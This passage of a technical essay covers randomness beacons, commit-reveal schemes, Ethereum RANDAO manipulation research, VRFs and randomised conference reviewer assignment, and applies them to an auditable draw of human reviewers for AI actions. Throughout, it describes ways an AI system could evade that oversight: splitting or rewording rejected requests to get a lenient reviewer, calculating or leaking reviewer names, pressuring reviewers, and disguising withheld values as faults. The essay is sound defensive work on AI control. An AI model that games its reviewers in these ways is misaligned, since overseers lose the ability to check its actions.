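Suppose three beacons each supply a number from 0 to 19 for a draw among 20 reviewers. The scheme adds the three numbers, divides by 20, and takes the remainder plus one. If the beacons supply 7, 12 and 18, the sum is 37 and the remainder is 17, which selects reviewer 18.

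One honest beacon is enough to make this draw fair, as long as the operators of the other beacons must choose their numbers without knowing the honest beacon's number. If the dishonest beacons supply 7 and 12, the honest one is still equally likely to add any number from 0 to 19, so every reviewer has a 5% chance of being picked.

The operator of the last beacon can defeat this if it sees the other numbers first. To get reviewer 5, it needs a remainder of 4, and the first two numbers add up to 19, so it supplies 5. Hashing the three values together instead of adding them makes this only slightly harder, because the operator can try values until one works. With sixty attempts, it would succeed about 95% of the time.

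NIST included commitments in its design to prevent this. Each beacon commits to its next random value a minute early, then all of them reveal at the same moment. Users should combine the committed values instead of the beacons' final outputs, which an operator may still be able to influence. They also need to save every commitment before the first value appears, and reject any beacon whose commitment arrives late.

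A beacon operator can still refuse to reveal its value, a problem that also affects commit-reveal schemes on blockchains. If the scheme then continues without that beacon, the operator can choose between two results. If one of 20 reviewers is lenient, this choice raises the chance of getting that reviewer from 5% to almost 10%.

It helps if the last source is one that nobody can adjust. Eastlake wanted a lottery to come last because nobody can adjust the result of a well-run one. Drand would also work, because its operators can't choose among several valid signatures. If enough of them colluded, they could tell the operator of an earlier beacon drand's output in advance, but the attack would then require both groups.

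### Using a beacon to assign reviewers

The IETF's draw suggests that an AI oversight scheme should register the request, fix the numbered pool of reviewers and name the exact pulse it will use, all before the random value exists. With a new pulse every minute, someone who could choose any pulse from the past hour would have 60 draws. If one reviewer in 20 were lenient, that person would have a 95% chance of finding a pulse that selects a lenient reviewer.

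If the scheme hashes the request together with the pulse, the AI system must not be able to edit the request afterwards. Otherwise it could add spaces or change a word until the hash selected a different reviewer. A serial number that the scheme assigns at registration avoids this.

With the NIST beacon, a request would wait about 30 seconds on average for the next pulse. That seems acceptable for a large payment or a software release, but perhaps not for an agent that needs approval for hundreds of small steps. A draw based entirely on public information also reveals the reviewer's name to everyone, including the AI system, unless the scheme adds a secret value.

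These beacons depend on cryptography that may not last as long as the oversight scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the algorithms in which they found weaknesses, so their joint statement isn't evidence that any particular beacon is unsafe. Beacons that rely on signatures still need a plan for replacing their signature schemes.

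## Ethereum's RANDAO: commit-reveal and the last participant's advantage

A group that doesn't want to depend on a beacon can produce its own random number with a commit-reveal scheme. Each participant commits to a secret number, then they all reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them. Nobody can choose the result, but whoever reveals last can work it out before the others and refuse to reveal their number.

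Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, has this weakness in RANDAO, the system that decides whose turn it is to add to the network's ledger. Researchers have calculated how much someone could gain by cheating and found no significant evidence of cheating in records up to October 2024.

### Two people and 20 reviewers

Suppose Ana and Ben want to pick one of 20 reviewers, and neither trusts the other. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 19, appends a long random string to prevent guessing, and publishes a hash of the two together. Once both hashes are public, Ana and Ben reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's match the published hash. They add the two numbers, divide by 20, and add one to the remainder to get the reviewer's number.

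If Ana picked 14 and Ben picked 9, the sum is 23 and the remainder is 3, which selects reviewer 4. Each had to commit before seeing the other's number, so every reviewer is equally likely as long as Ana or Ben picked honestly at random, as with combined beacons.

Ben could try publishing Ana's hash as his own. After she revealed her number and string, he would reveal the same ones. The sum would then be twice Ana's number, so the remainder would always be even and only odd-numbered reviewers could be chosen. To prevent this, each person can include their name in the text they hash.

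Refusing to reveal is harder to prevent. If Ana reveals 14 first, Ben can work out that his 9 would select reviewer 4. If he doesn't like reviewer 4, he can say that his computer crashed and he lost the string, and Ana can't tell whether this is true.

If they start again, Ben gets a new draw, and he can do the same thing again. If they use Ana's number alone, it selects reviewer 15, so Ben can choose between reviewers 4 and 15. Agreeing to reveal at the same moment doesn't help much, because Ben can wait for Ana's message before sending his own.

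### How much the last participants gain

Someone who controls the last k contributions can reveal or withhold each one, and so choose among up to 2^k possible results. With 2^k results, each independently having probability p of selecting a lenient reviewer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^(2^k).

| Final contributions controlled | Possible results | Chance of a lenient reviewer, if 1 in 20 is lenient |
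|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.75% |
| 2 | 4 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 34% |
| 4 | 16 | 56% |
| 5 | 32 | 81% |

The formula assumes that the results are independent, that withholding is free, and that the attacker's contributions all come after the last honest one. An attacker who has to decide before an honest participant reveals can't yet compare the results.

### What each validator contributes

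Ethereum's ledger is a blockchain, a chain of blocks that each contain a batch of transactions. About a million validators maintain it, each of which has deposited a stake of at least 32 units of Ethereum's currency. One company can run many validators. In each 12-second slot, one validator, the proposer, may publish a block. An epoch is 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes.

RANDAO keeps a running 256-bit value. Each proposer signs the current epoch number with its private key and includes the signature in its block. The network hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running value by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The value at the end of an epoch determines the 32 proposers of the epoch after next.

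Ethereum uses BLS signatures. As in drand, only one signature is valid each time, so a proposer can't try several contributions and pick the best. Other validators can check the signature with the public key but can't calculate it in advance. The public key works as a commitment that the validator made when it joined. The proposer can only contribute this one value or withhold its block and contribute nothing, as eth2book's *Randomness* explains.

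If a proposer skips its slot, the running value stays the same. Suppose the value has only four bits and stands at 1010 before the last two slots of an epoch. One attacker controls both slots, and its contributions are 0110 and 0011.

| Second-to-last slot | Last slot | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Publish | 1111 |
| Publish | Skip | 1100 |
| Skip | Publish | 1001 |
| Skip | Skip | 1010 |

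The attacker can calculate all four values before the first of these slots and work out which proposers each would select. It loses the block reward for each slot it skips.

Early designs for Ethereum used a more literal form of commit-reveal, and *EIP-8321* (Wedderburn, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from July 2026, would bring it back. A validator starts with a secret, hashes it tens of thousands of times in a row, and publishes only the last hash. At each turn, the validator reveals the hash before the one it last published, and anyone can check that hashing the new value once gives the previous one.

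*Post-Quantum EIPs for Hegota* (Kim, 2026) reports that developers discussed a draft change to make Ethereum's randomness resistant to quantum computers, which could eventually recover validators' private keys from their BLS public keys. An attacker with those keys could calculate every other validator's contribution. It wouldn't need the last slots in the epoch, because revealing or withholding in any k of its slots would give it 2^k results to compare. Under the draft, proposers could still withhold their contributions.

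*EIP-7998* (La Rocca and Aryaethn, 2025) would instead have proposers sign the previous epoch's random value and the slot number. Each contribution would then come from a verifiable random function, a keyed function whose output only the key holder can compute but anyone can check afterwards. This would make contributions harder to know far in advance, but it wouldn't force a proposer to publish one either.

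### Gains from skipping slots

In *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the best strategy for an attacker who only skips slots. They assumed a single attacker, other validators who always publish, and blocks all worth the same. The attacker weighs the blocks it gives up against the blocks it gains later. It also values the final slots of the later epoch, because they let it manipulate RANDAO again. For an attacker with 20% of the stake, having one final slot is worth about 0.9 blocks more in the long run than having none, and having three is worth 2.3 blocks more.

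Even so, this attacker would propose only 20.68% of blocks instead of 20%. The gain is small because the attacker loses rewards by skipping blocks and rarely controls several final slots in a row. With 20% of the stake, it controls the last three slots of an epoch less than 1% of the time.

Blocks differ in value, however, because a proposer can earn extra by choosing and ordering transactions, and some schemes for doing this need several blocks in a row. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) models a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks for any run of five or more. With this bonus, an attacker with 30% of the stake could increase its income by over 10%, compared with 4.8% when all blocks are equal. The researchers chose the bonus for illustration and note that such schemes are not yet common on Ethereum.

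### Removing someone else's block

In January 2025 Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, added a second method, in which the attacker removes an honest validator's block and so cancels its contribution. In the simplest case, the attacker has the second-to-last slot of an epoch and the first slot of the next one, with an honest proposer in between:

1. The attacker builds a block in its first slot but keeps it secret. Its own validators vote for it.
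2. The honest proposer, who can't see the secret block, builds on the block before it.
3. In the next slot, the attacker publishes a new block on top of its secret one, which creates a rival branch, or fork.

Validators follow the branch with more votes. If the attacker has a share α of the stake, its branch has α from each of two slots, plus a temporary bonus of 0.4 that Ethereum gives to a block published on time. The honest branch has 1 − α. The attack works if:

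2α + 0.4 ≥ 1 − α

This requires at least 20% of the stake, although an attacker with more slots before the honest block needs less. The attacker keeps both of its blocks, whereas it would have lost one by skipping. But it has to hide the first block before it knows the honest contribution. If that contribution is favourable, the attacker can abandon its fork, but it then loses the hidden block.

The table shows the share of blocks an attacker could propose.

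| Share of stake | Skipping only | Skipping and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |
| 45% | 48.49% | 53.78% |

Nagy and colleagues assumed that messages arrive within four seconds and that the attacker's share of the stake stays constant. They couldn't prove that their strategy was the best, so an attacker with a better one might gain more.

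### Aiming for one slot

These averages are a poor guide to reviewer draws, where an attacker may care about a single case. In *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* (2023), Toni Wahrstätter noted that a validator could use skipping to get a specific slot, such as one when a token sale takes place.

*RANDAO target slot attack analysis* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) simulates this attack with both skipping and forking. The attacker starts several epochs early and waits for a favourable position near the end of an epoch. It then keeps choosing results that give it another such position, until it reaches the epoch that decides the target slot. An attacker with 28% of the stake, as much as the largest staking pool had, would get the slot 65% of the time, and one with 33% would get it 99.5% of the time.

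This suggests that a reviewer draw would have the same problem if each result determined who contributes to the next. Keeping the same contributors for every draw, or choosing them with separate randomness, can avoid the problem.

### Looking for manipulation on the live chain

A validator that skips slots to manipulate RANDAO should miss more slots at the end of an epoch than earlier in it. Alpturer and Weinberg checked about 125,000 epochs and found no significant rise in missed slots at the end. Validators missed about 0.95% of slots overall.

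Nagy and colleagues examined the period from 22 September 2022 to 1 October 2024. Lido, the largest staking pool, held at least the last slot of an epoch 47,694 times. In 12,883 of these cases, it published all its final blocks even though skipping at least one would have been more profitable. They also tested 80 epochs in which Lido missed a final slot. After these misses, Lido received 746 slots, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, received 222 slots after its misses, compared with 228 expected by chance.

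Researchers found two cases in which Lido's blocks displaced someone else's near the end of an epoch and Lido later received eight slots instead of seven. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and forks also happen accidentally when messages are late.

This is good evidence against systematic manipulation by the big pools during those two years, but it can't rule out an occasional attack. When a validator skips a slot, its contribution never becomes public, so nobody else can calculate what the result would have been. An AI system that had taken over one committee member's computer could similarly disguise a withheld number as an ordinary fault.

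Nagy and colleagues also expect a market in bribes. A validator with the last slot could publish its contribution early, let everyone work out the result with and without it, and skip the slot for whoever pays the most. The last member of a reviewer committee could sell the same choice, even if they didn't care who the reviewer was.

### Default values and penalties

The simplest remedy for missing reveals is a default value. RANDAO already has one, since a missed block counts as zero. A default adds almost no overhead, keeps the system running and prevents an endless series of redraws. But because the default is known, the last participant can compare the results of revealing and withholding.

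Penalties make withholding more expensive. Alpturer and colleagues tested a fine for proposers who miss any of the last eight slots of an epoch:

fine = κ × (1 + m/8) × Σ (8 − i)/8

Here κ sets the overall level of the fine, m is the number of slots missed, and the sum is over the missed slots, with i = 0 for the last slot and i = 7 for the eighth from the end. Missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, missing the last two costs 2.34κ, and missing only the eighth from the end costs 0.14κ. With a large enough κ, honest behaviour became practically the best strategy for attackers with 5–10% of the stake, the range tested, though attackers with more stake needed larger fines.

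The fine also penalizes honest validators who have technical problems. Small operators accidentally miss roughly 1–2% of their slots, though few of these misses fall at the end of an epoch. Longer epochs also reduce the gains from manipulation but don't eliminate them.

In a reviewer draw, the right fine for refusing to reveal a value depends on what happens next. Suppose that a lenient reviewer is worth $100,000 to an attacker, and that one reviewer in 20 is lenient. If the scheme substitutes a default value, the last participant knows both possible results and withholds only when doing so is certain to produce a lenient reviewer, so the fine has to exceed $100,000 to deter this. If the scheme starts a new draw instead, the attacker pays the fine for only a 5% chance of a lenient reviewer, and any fine above $5,000 makes that a losing bet on average. An attacker willing to lose money could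 still keep refusing, and every refusal delays the decision.

*Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes another option, which is to randomise the order in which participants reveal so that it is harder to be last. A single dishonest member in a committee of five would then be last a fifth of the time, so the chance of a lenient reviewer would rise from 5% to about 6% instead of 9.75%. This reduces the advantage with little extra work, but the committee needs a fair way to choose the order.

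### Recovering a withheld secret

Threshold recovery removes the advantage of refusing to reveal a secret. Each participant splits their secret into shares and gives one to every member of the group, much as drand's operators hold shares of a key. If someone then refuses to reveal, enough of the others can combine their shares to recover the secret. Do, Tran and Le (2024) propose this for Ethereum in *RANDAO-based RNG*. In their analysis, it prevents the attack "under favorable network conditions", which are needed because the shares have to arrive in time.

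If any three members of a five-member committee can recover a secret, one or two dishonest members can't learn the others' secrets early, and the honest members can recover anything they withhold. Three dishonest members can defeat the scheme by combining their shares to learn the result early and then withholding their own secrets, which the two honest members can't recover.

Everyone should publish their commitments before anyone hands out shares. Otherwise three colluding members could learn the honest members' secrets first and choose their own numbers to control the result. Members also need a way to check their shares before the reveals start, since a dishonest member could hand out false ones that make recovery fail. Anyone who fails to provide valid shares can be left out while one or two dishonest members still couldn't know the result.

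A recovered secret also gives the committee evidence that is not available in Ethereum. The committee can calculate what the result would have been without the secret and see whether the member who refused to reveal it stood to gain.

banri, vita and Hiro, in *Unpredictable RANDAO*, suggest a related change in which a committee of 16 validators jointly signs each contribution, and at least 11 must take part. A proposer couldn't calculate its contribution in advance. By their analysis, an attacker with the last k slots would have only k + 1 possible results instead of 2^k, or four instead of eight with three slots. The price is extra communication and a new way to fail, because six members who refuse to sign can block a contribution.

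### Verifiable delay functions

A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a known minimum time to compute, but its output is quick to check. The participants reveal their numbers by a deadline, and the scheme then runs the combined value through the VDF to get the result. If the VDF takes longer to compute than the time allowed for revealing, the last participant must decide whether to reveal before knowing what either choice would produce.

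One common design repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Starting with 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16, 25 and so on. Each step needs the previous answer, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. A short proof lets others check the final answer without repeating all the steps.

But anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the steps in between and work out that the thousandth answer is the same as the fourth, 25. A real VDF of this kind uses a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody must know its factors. It is difficult to generate such a number while keeping its factors secret. CoinDesk described a procedure for up to 1,024 participants that was meant to keep the factors secret unless all the participants colluded. The company ZenGo found a flaw that would have let anyone who saw the record of the procedure learn the factors.

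Faster hardware is another risk. In eth2book's example, a specialised device takes 20 seconds to do the calculation and the best device anyone else could build takes five, so the time allowed for revealing must be under five seconds. With the same fourfold margin, a committee that allows ten minutes for reveals needs a calculation that takes its own machine more than 40 minutes.

Nagy and colleagues point out that a VDF can work even if most participants are dishonest, but they warn that VDFs are hard to deploy and have demanding hardware requirements. The 2023 edition of eth2book reported that Ethereum had no active plan to introduce one and that recent research had made the prospect more distant. In AI oversight, the scheme's security would also depend on the AI system being unable to find a mathematical shortcut or get much faster hardware.

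### What suits a small committee of auditors

Suppose five auditors run the draw, and one or more of them may be dishonest.

| Method | Dishonest auditors needed to bias the draw |
|---|---|
| Commit-reveal with a default value | 1 |
| The same, with a fine | 1, if the result is worth more than the fine |
| Threshold recovery by any three | 3 |
| VDF with a long enough delay | 5 |

Threshold recovery is probably the best choice for such a committee. Five auditors can exchange shares with only 20 messages, which is far easier than exchanging them among a million validators, and they can wait a few minutes for a late message. They don't need special hardware or a fine large enough to outweigh every possible bribe. A VDF makes more sense if three of the five might plausibly collude and the AI action can wait for the calculation.

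The committee may not need to generate its own randomness. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes an audit method that uses commit-reveal only for the data under audit and takes its random values from drand. The paper rejects RANDAO because the last proposers in an epoch can bias it. Auditors who accept drand's operators as independent could also use its values to draw reviewers.

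## An auditable draw for reviewers of AI actions

Five auditors can generate one random number together, but an AI oversight scheme may need thousands of draws a day. The scheme also has to hide each reviewer's name from the AI system during the review and let outsiders confirm afterwards that nobody chose the reviewer on purpose. It can do both by combining a randomness beacon with a verifiable random function.

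### How AI requests differ from court cases

An AI system can submit requests faster than people can review them. If each review takes five minutes, 20 reviewers working without a break can handle four requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, they could review only 4%. They would then have to review every high-risk action and a random sample of the rest, and an attacker could try to predict which actions will be sampled as well as who will review them.

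An AI system can also reword or split a rejected action and resubmit it with almost no effort. Ten disguised attempts would give it a 40% chance of reaching the only lenient reviewer in a pool of 20.

The AI system may have written the assignment software, as Tipton wrote the software for the lotteries. If few people are qualified to assess a change, such as one to a payment system, the reviewer may be as easy to guess as a judge drawn from one of Poland's small pools.

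### Proving that a draw followed the rules

The US State Department runs an annual lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) uses it to show how an agency could prove that a draw was fair. The lottery software apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. In the lottery for fiscal year 2012, the department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing all the data wouldn't be acceptable, because many applicants don't want others to know that they applied.

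In the proposed redesign, the department commits to its source code well before the draw, and it also commits to the applications it has received. It then computes every random choice from one seed. The seed combines a value from a trusted third party, a value the department committed to earlier, and an identifier that the department can't change.

Finally, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications, produced the announced winners. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. If someone challenged the result, a court could order the department to reveal the code and data and check them against the commitments.

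Kroll and colleagues warn that an official who knows a sequence of random values in advance can "shop" by changing the order of decisions. In a reviewer draw, an insider could hold back a request until a lenient reviewer was next. Numbering requests in order of arrival, before the random value exists, prevents this.

They also point out that a rule can be followed consistently and still be a bad rule. For example, a provably fair draw could select from 20 reviewers who all approve everything.

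### Why a public draw reveals too much

Visa lottery winners can be announced immediately, but the name of a drawn reviewer has to stay secret for a while. If the scheme used only public information, as the IETF does, the AI system could calculate the reviewer's name as soon as the beacon value appeared. It would then have the whole review period to pressure that person or tailor its answers to them. If the operator used private randomness instead, nobody else could check the draw.

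As a compromise, the operator could commit to a secret each morning, mix it with a beacon value for each draw, and reveal it in the evening. But revealing the secret would expose every reviewer drawn that day, including those who hadn't finished their reviews. The operator also couldn't prove that one disputed draw was fair without exposing the others.

A verifiable random function (VRF) lets the operator prove one draw at a time. The operator generates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the secret key produces one output and a short proof. Anyone with the public key, the input and the proof can check the output, but it looks random to anyone who has neither the secret key nor the proof.

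### How a VRF works

*RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, specifies two types of VRF. One uses RSA, a common method for digital signatures. For a small example, suppose the public rule is to cube a number, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, and a hash turns the input into 5. The operator then has to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5.

The secret key, 7, makes this easy. The operator raises 5 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14. Anyone can check that 14³ is 2,744, or 83 × 33 + 5, which leaves a remainder of 5. The proof is 14, and the random output is a hash of 14. With a divisor this small, an outsider could find the answer by trying all 33 possibilities, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

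Only 14 works in this example, so the operator can't choose between several valid outputs. A dishonest operator might publish a faulty key to get that choice. If the divisor were 91, nine numbers would have cubes that leave a remainder of 1, so the operator could pick from nine outputs for that input.

The RSA type doesn't protect against faulty keys unless the operator adds checks. The elliptic-curve type allows only one output per input, even if the operator generated the key dishonestly. That makes it the better choice for a reviewer draw, provided the curve comes from a trusted source.

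The public key therefore commits the operator to every future output. But an operator who knew the inputs in advance could generate many keys, test them, and publish the one that selected their preferred reviewers. The operator can't do this if the input includes a beacon value released after the key is published. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the elliptic-curve type's output is unpredictable if its input is, however the operator generated the key. This protection requires users to turn on a check of the public key.

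The beacon value stops the operator from predicting the draw, and the secret key stops the AI system from calculating the reviewer's name. The operator has to keep the proof private during the review, because anyone who has it can work out the output. They can also use it to test guesses about the input, so the input should contain a serial number instead of confidential details about the request.

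### If the key leaks

Someone who steals the key can calculate each reviewer's name as soon as the beacon value appears. The draw is then no more secret than a public one, but the thief still can't change the result or learn the name before submitting a request.

A leak would be much worse without a beacon value. If the input were only a serial number, the thief could work out the reviewers for the next thousand requests and time a submission to get a lenient reviewer, as an attacker could with a seed recovered from the clock.

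The published proofs wouldn't show that anyone had stolen the key. The operator can limit the damage by publishing a new public key every day and storing the secret key on a separate device that the AI system can't access. The device should also generate the key, because the AI system might already know the key if it wrote the program that generated it.

If the operator discovers that the key has leaked, it can add a second reviewer, drawn with a new key, to each unfinished review, while still requiring the first reviewer's approval. Replacing the first reviewer would give an attacker a reason to leak the key on purpose, because the leak would get them a redraw.

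### Letting expertise count

A draw that gives all staff an equal chance might send a database change to someone who knows only about payments. Scientific conferences have the same problem on a larger scale. They also have to deal with collusion rings, whose members manipulate the assignment to review each other's papers, as Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah describe in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*.

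To apply Jecmen and colleagues' proposed cap on the probability of each pairing, software first finds the probabilities that give the highest expected match score within the cap and each referee's workload limits. It then draws an assignment at random so that each pairing occurs with its chosen probability. If two referees each have a 50% chance of getting each of two papers, a separate coin toss for each paper could give both to the same referee, so the software makes one joint choice that gives each referee one paper.

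In a simulation, a malicious referee bid for one paper and against all others. Under the usual fixed assignment, bidding this way raised the chance that the referee with the eighth-best text match would get the paper from 0% to 100%. A 50% cap reduced that chance to 50%. The researchers could also prevent two referees from the same group, such as a university, from reviewing the same paper. With groups of 15, this caused no further loss of match quality.

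A cap doesn't always spread the probability as widely as it could. With three equally suitable referees and a cap of 50%, chances of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same expected score as a third each. Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, therefore adjust the score to favour an even spread. One version replaces each probability x with:

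f(x) = x − βx²

If β is 0.5 and each referee's match score is 1, the uneven split scores 0.75 and the even split scores 0.83, so the software chooses the even one.

### What randomisation cost in practice

The 90.8% figure for a 50% cap measures predicted match scores. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect on real reviews, using referees' ratings of their own expertise. Because the assignments were randomized, they could reweight the reviews to estimate the results under other caps.

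At a 2021 privacy workshop with 95 papers and a 50% cap, removing the cap would have made little difference to reviewers' self-rated expertise. At the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), with 8,450 papers and a 52% cap, a looser cap would have raised it slightly. Randomness therefore seems to reduce expertise less than the match scores suggest, but self-ratings don't measure whether reviewers made the right decisions.

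Organisers changed some assignments by hand afterwards, including three at the workshop. In an AI oversight scheme, such changes should count as redraws and appear in the log with a reason.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS used the method with the adjusted score in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that it kept 98% of the best possible match quality and tripled the number of possible pairings to 191,266. But the highest chance for any pairing was 90%, which offers little protection against a determined colluder.

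The software also produced 12 complete assignments, and the programme committee chose one after looking at their statistics. Nothing suggests that the committee favoured anyone. But if each assignment were sampled independently and had a 50% chance of including a wanted pairing, at least one of the 12 would almost certainly include it. A reviewer scheme should therefore draw only one assignment and use it.

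AAAI's 2026 conference matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 referees. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that kept 97.2% of the best match quality in the first phase and took less than 30 minutes. The method also penalised pairs of referees who had bid for each other's papers, which cut such reciprocal assignments from 950 to zero. Bids still mattered a great deal, since more than half of the referees who made a positive bid received only papers they had bid for.

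These results show that the losses from random assignment are tolerable. Jecmen and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show how much fraud it prevented, because nobody knows which referees were colluding.

Capping each reviewer's chance of selection at 25% guarantees at least 2 bits of min-entropy and requires at least four qualified reviewers. The oversight scheme should judge expertise from the type of action, because an AI system could word its request to manipulate a score based on the wording.

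### The complete draw

The following design is a synthesis of these methods and those from the earlier cases. It is a proposal, not a tested system.

1. Before each day begins, the operator publishes a new VRF public key and commitments to the roster, the reviewers' weights, the exclusion rules and the source code.
2. When a request arrives, the scheme gives it the next serial number and records a hash of the exact action, so the AI system can't edit it later.
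3. The scheme applies the exclusion rules and commits to the numbered pool in an append-only log, a record that nobody can alter without detection.
4. Independent organisations, called witnesses, sign a hash of the latest version of the log. The request must use the second beacon value published after they sign.
5. The device that holds the secret key applies the VRF to the serial number, the attempt number and the beacon value. The output selects a reviewer from the pool.
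6. The device notifies the reviewer through a channel that the AI system can't read. It doesn't need to log the name yet, because the key, the pool and the beacon value already determine it.
7. The reviewer signs a decision. Before carrying out an approved action, a separate program checks the VRF proof, the reviewer's signature and the hash of the action.
8. Once the review is over, the operator publishes the proof and the numbered pool, and outsiders recompute the draw.

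The operator can shuffle the reviewers' numbers every day and show the real names only to auditors. Otherwise the AI system could gradually learn which reviewers approve the most.

Each redraw needs a reason from a fixed list, such as a conflict of interest, and uses a new beacon value. If a request has already had two redraws, it goes to a senior panel. If one reviewer in an equally weighted pool of 20 is lenient, three draws without replacement have a 15% chance of selecting that reviewer.

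A resubmitted action goes back to its first reviewer. The scheme identifies resubmissions by comparing what the requests would do, such as which account they would pay or which files they would change, instead of how they describe it. In doubtful cases, the first reviewer decides whether the request is new. This will sometimes send a reviewer an unrelated request, but mistaking a resubmission for a new request would give the AI system another draw.

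Outsiders can check the result without trusting AI-written software by writing their own short program to verify the proof and repeat the arithmetic. This check wouldn't reveal a hidden function that leaked names or keys, so someone still has to review the code on the device.

Computers can recheck every draw, but people have to check whether exclusions and redraws were justified. If 1% of those decisions were improper, a random sample of 300 would include at least one improper decision about 95% of the time. The auditors should pick the sample with a later beacon value, so that nobody can prepare for it.

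### An example with 20 reviewers

Suppose reviewers 1 to 16 work full-time and have a weight of 2, and reviewers 17 to 20 work half-time and have a weight of 1. An AI system asks to pay a supplier $80,000. Reviewer 3 has a conflict of interest and reviewer 18 is on leave, so 18 reviewers remain, with a total weight of 33.

The scheme gives each reviewer as many tickets as their weight, and the tickets are numbered from 0 to 32 across all reviewers. Reviewer 1 has tickets 0 and 1, reviewer 2 has 2 and 3, and reviewer 4 has 4 and 5. A full-time reviewer has a 6.1% chance of being selected, and a half-time reviewer has a 3% chance.

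Real VRF outputs are far longer, but suppose this one is 583,214. Dividing it by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, so reviewer 4 gets the request.

| Time | Event | What the AI system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The operator publishes the day's commitments | The public key, but not the roster |
| 10:00:00 | The scheme registers request 4,172 | The serial number |
| 10:00:02 | Witnesses sign the log | Which beacon value the draw will use |
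| 10:00:07 | The beacon value appears | The value, but not the reviewer |
| 10:25 | Reviewer 4 rejects the payment | The decision |
| Next day | The operator publishes the proof and pool | That reviewer number 4 made the decision |

At 11:00 the AI system requests two payments of $40,000 to one account. The scheme sends both requests to reviewer 4 because they name the same account.

Suppose reviewer 4 had instead reported a conflict of interest at 10:05. The scheme would remove that reviewer's two tickets, renumber the other 31 and wait for a new beacon value. If the new output were 912,655, the remainder would be 15, which belongs to reviewer 10.

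### Delay and cost

With drand's quicknet, which publishes every three seconds, the second value arrives three to six seconds after the witnesses sign. The human review will usually take far longer than the draw. Any number of requests can use the same beacon value, because each request has its own serial number and therefore a different VRF output.

If the beacon stops, requests should wait. A scheme that switched to the operator's own random numbers would give an attacker a reason to cut the connection. The scheme also shouldn't draw another reviewer if the operator fails to produce a proof. The action stays blocked until the operator produces it, so an operator who dislikes the result can delay the action but can't get a different reviewer.

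The calculations take little computing power. A proof from one of the elliptic-curve versions is 80 bytes long, so a million proofs take up 80 megabytes. Goldberg and colleagues note that the mathematical security guarantee weakens as one key produces more proofs, losing about 20 bits after a million, though no known attack exploits this. Changing the key every day keeps the loss small.

Most of the cost would be for reviewers, witnesses and auditors. Skipping busy reviewers would save time, but an AI system could exploit this, just as it could exploit Poland's workload rule. Fixed daily weights prevent this, although some requests will wait for a busy reviewer.

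### Collusion after assignment

Hiding the name doesn't stop a corrupt reviewer from contacting the submitter. The randomised conference assignments don't solve this problem either. The name may also leak in other ways, for example if the AI system can read staff calendars or recognise a reviewer's writing style. Sending questions through a standard form would make the writing style harder to recognise.

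The strongest defence is to require two reviewers to approve the most dangerous actions.

| Lenient reviewers in a pool of 20 | Chance that a single reviewer is lenient | Chance that both of two reviewers are lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 5.3% |

Having two reviewers decide on a dangerous action doubles the work. Neither should know who the other is until both have decided. For less dangerous actions, a second reviewer could recheck a random 10% of approvals, much as a technical agency rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. A reviewer who wrongly approved ten actions would then have a 65% chance of facing at least one recheck. But a recheck comes too late if the action can't be undone.

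### A corrupt roster

A commitment shows that the roster didn't change after publication, but not that the people on it are real or suitable. Kroll and colleagues raise this problem for the visa lottery, where an official could add fake applicants and give any visas they won to favoured people. If an insider added five fake accounts to a roster of 20 equally weighted reviewers, those accounts would receive 20% of requests, and every proof would still be valid.

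Someone outside the operator's control should therefore compare the roster with staff records and give each reviewer a signing key in person. Reviewers should be able to confirm that they are on the roster with the right weight. Auditors also need every earlier version of the roster so they can spot temporary removals like those of the five judges in Skopje.

These checks work less well in a small team. If only four people understand a system and their manager chooses all of them, the manager can influence every review without tampering with the draw. Borrowing qualified reviewers from another organisation would help, but they would need access to confidential information.

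### A compromised log

An append-only log can use a tree of hashes to make alterations visible. With eight entries, the software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs to make four new ones, then two, then one. Changing any entry changes the final hash, so a witness who kept a copy of the original final hash can detect the change. The operator can prove that the third entry is in the log by supplying only three other hashes, or about 20 if the log has a million entries.

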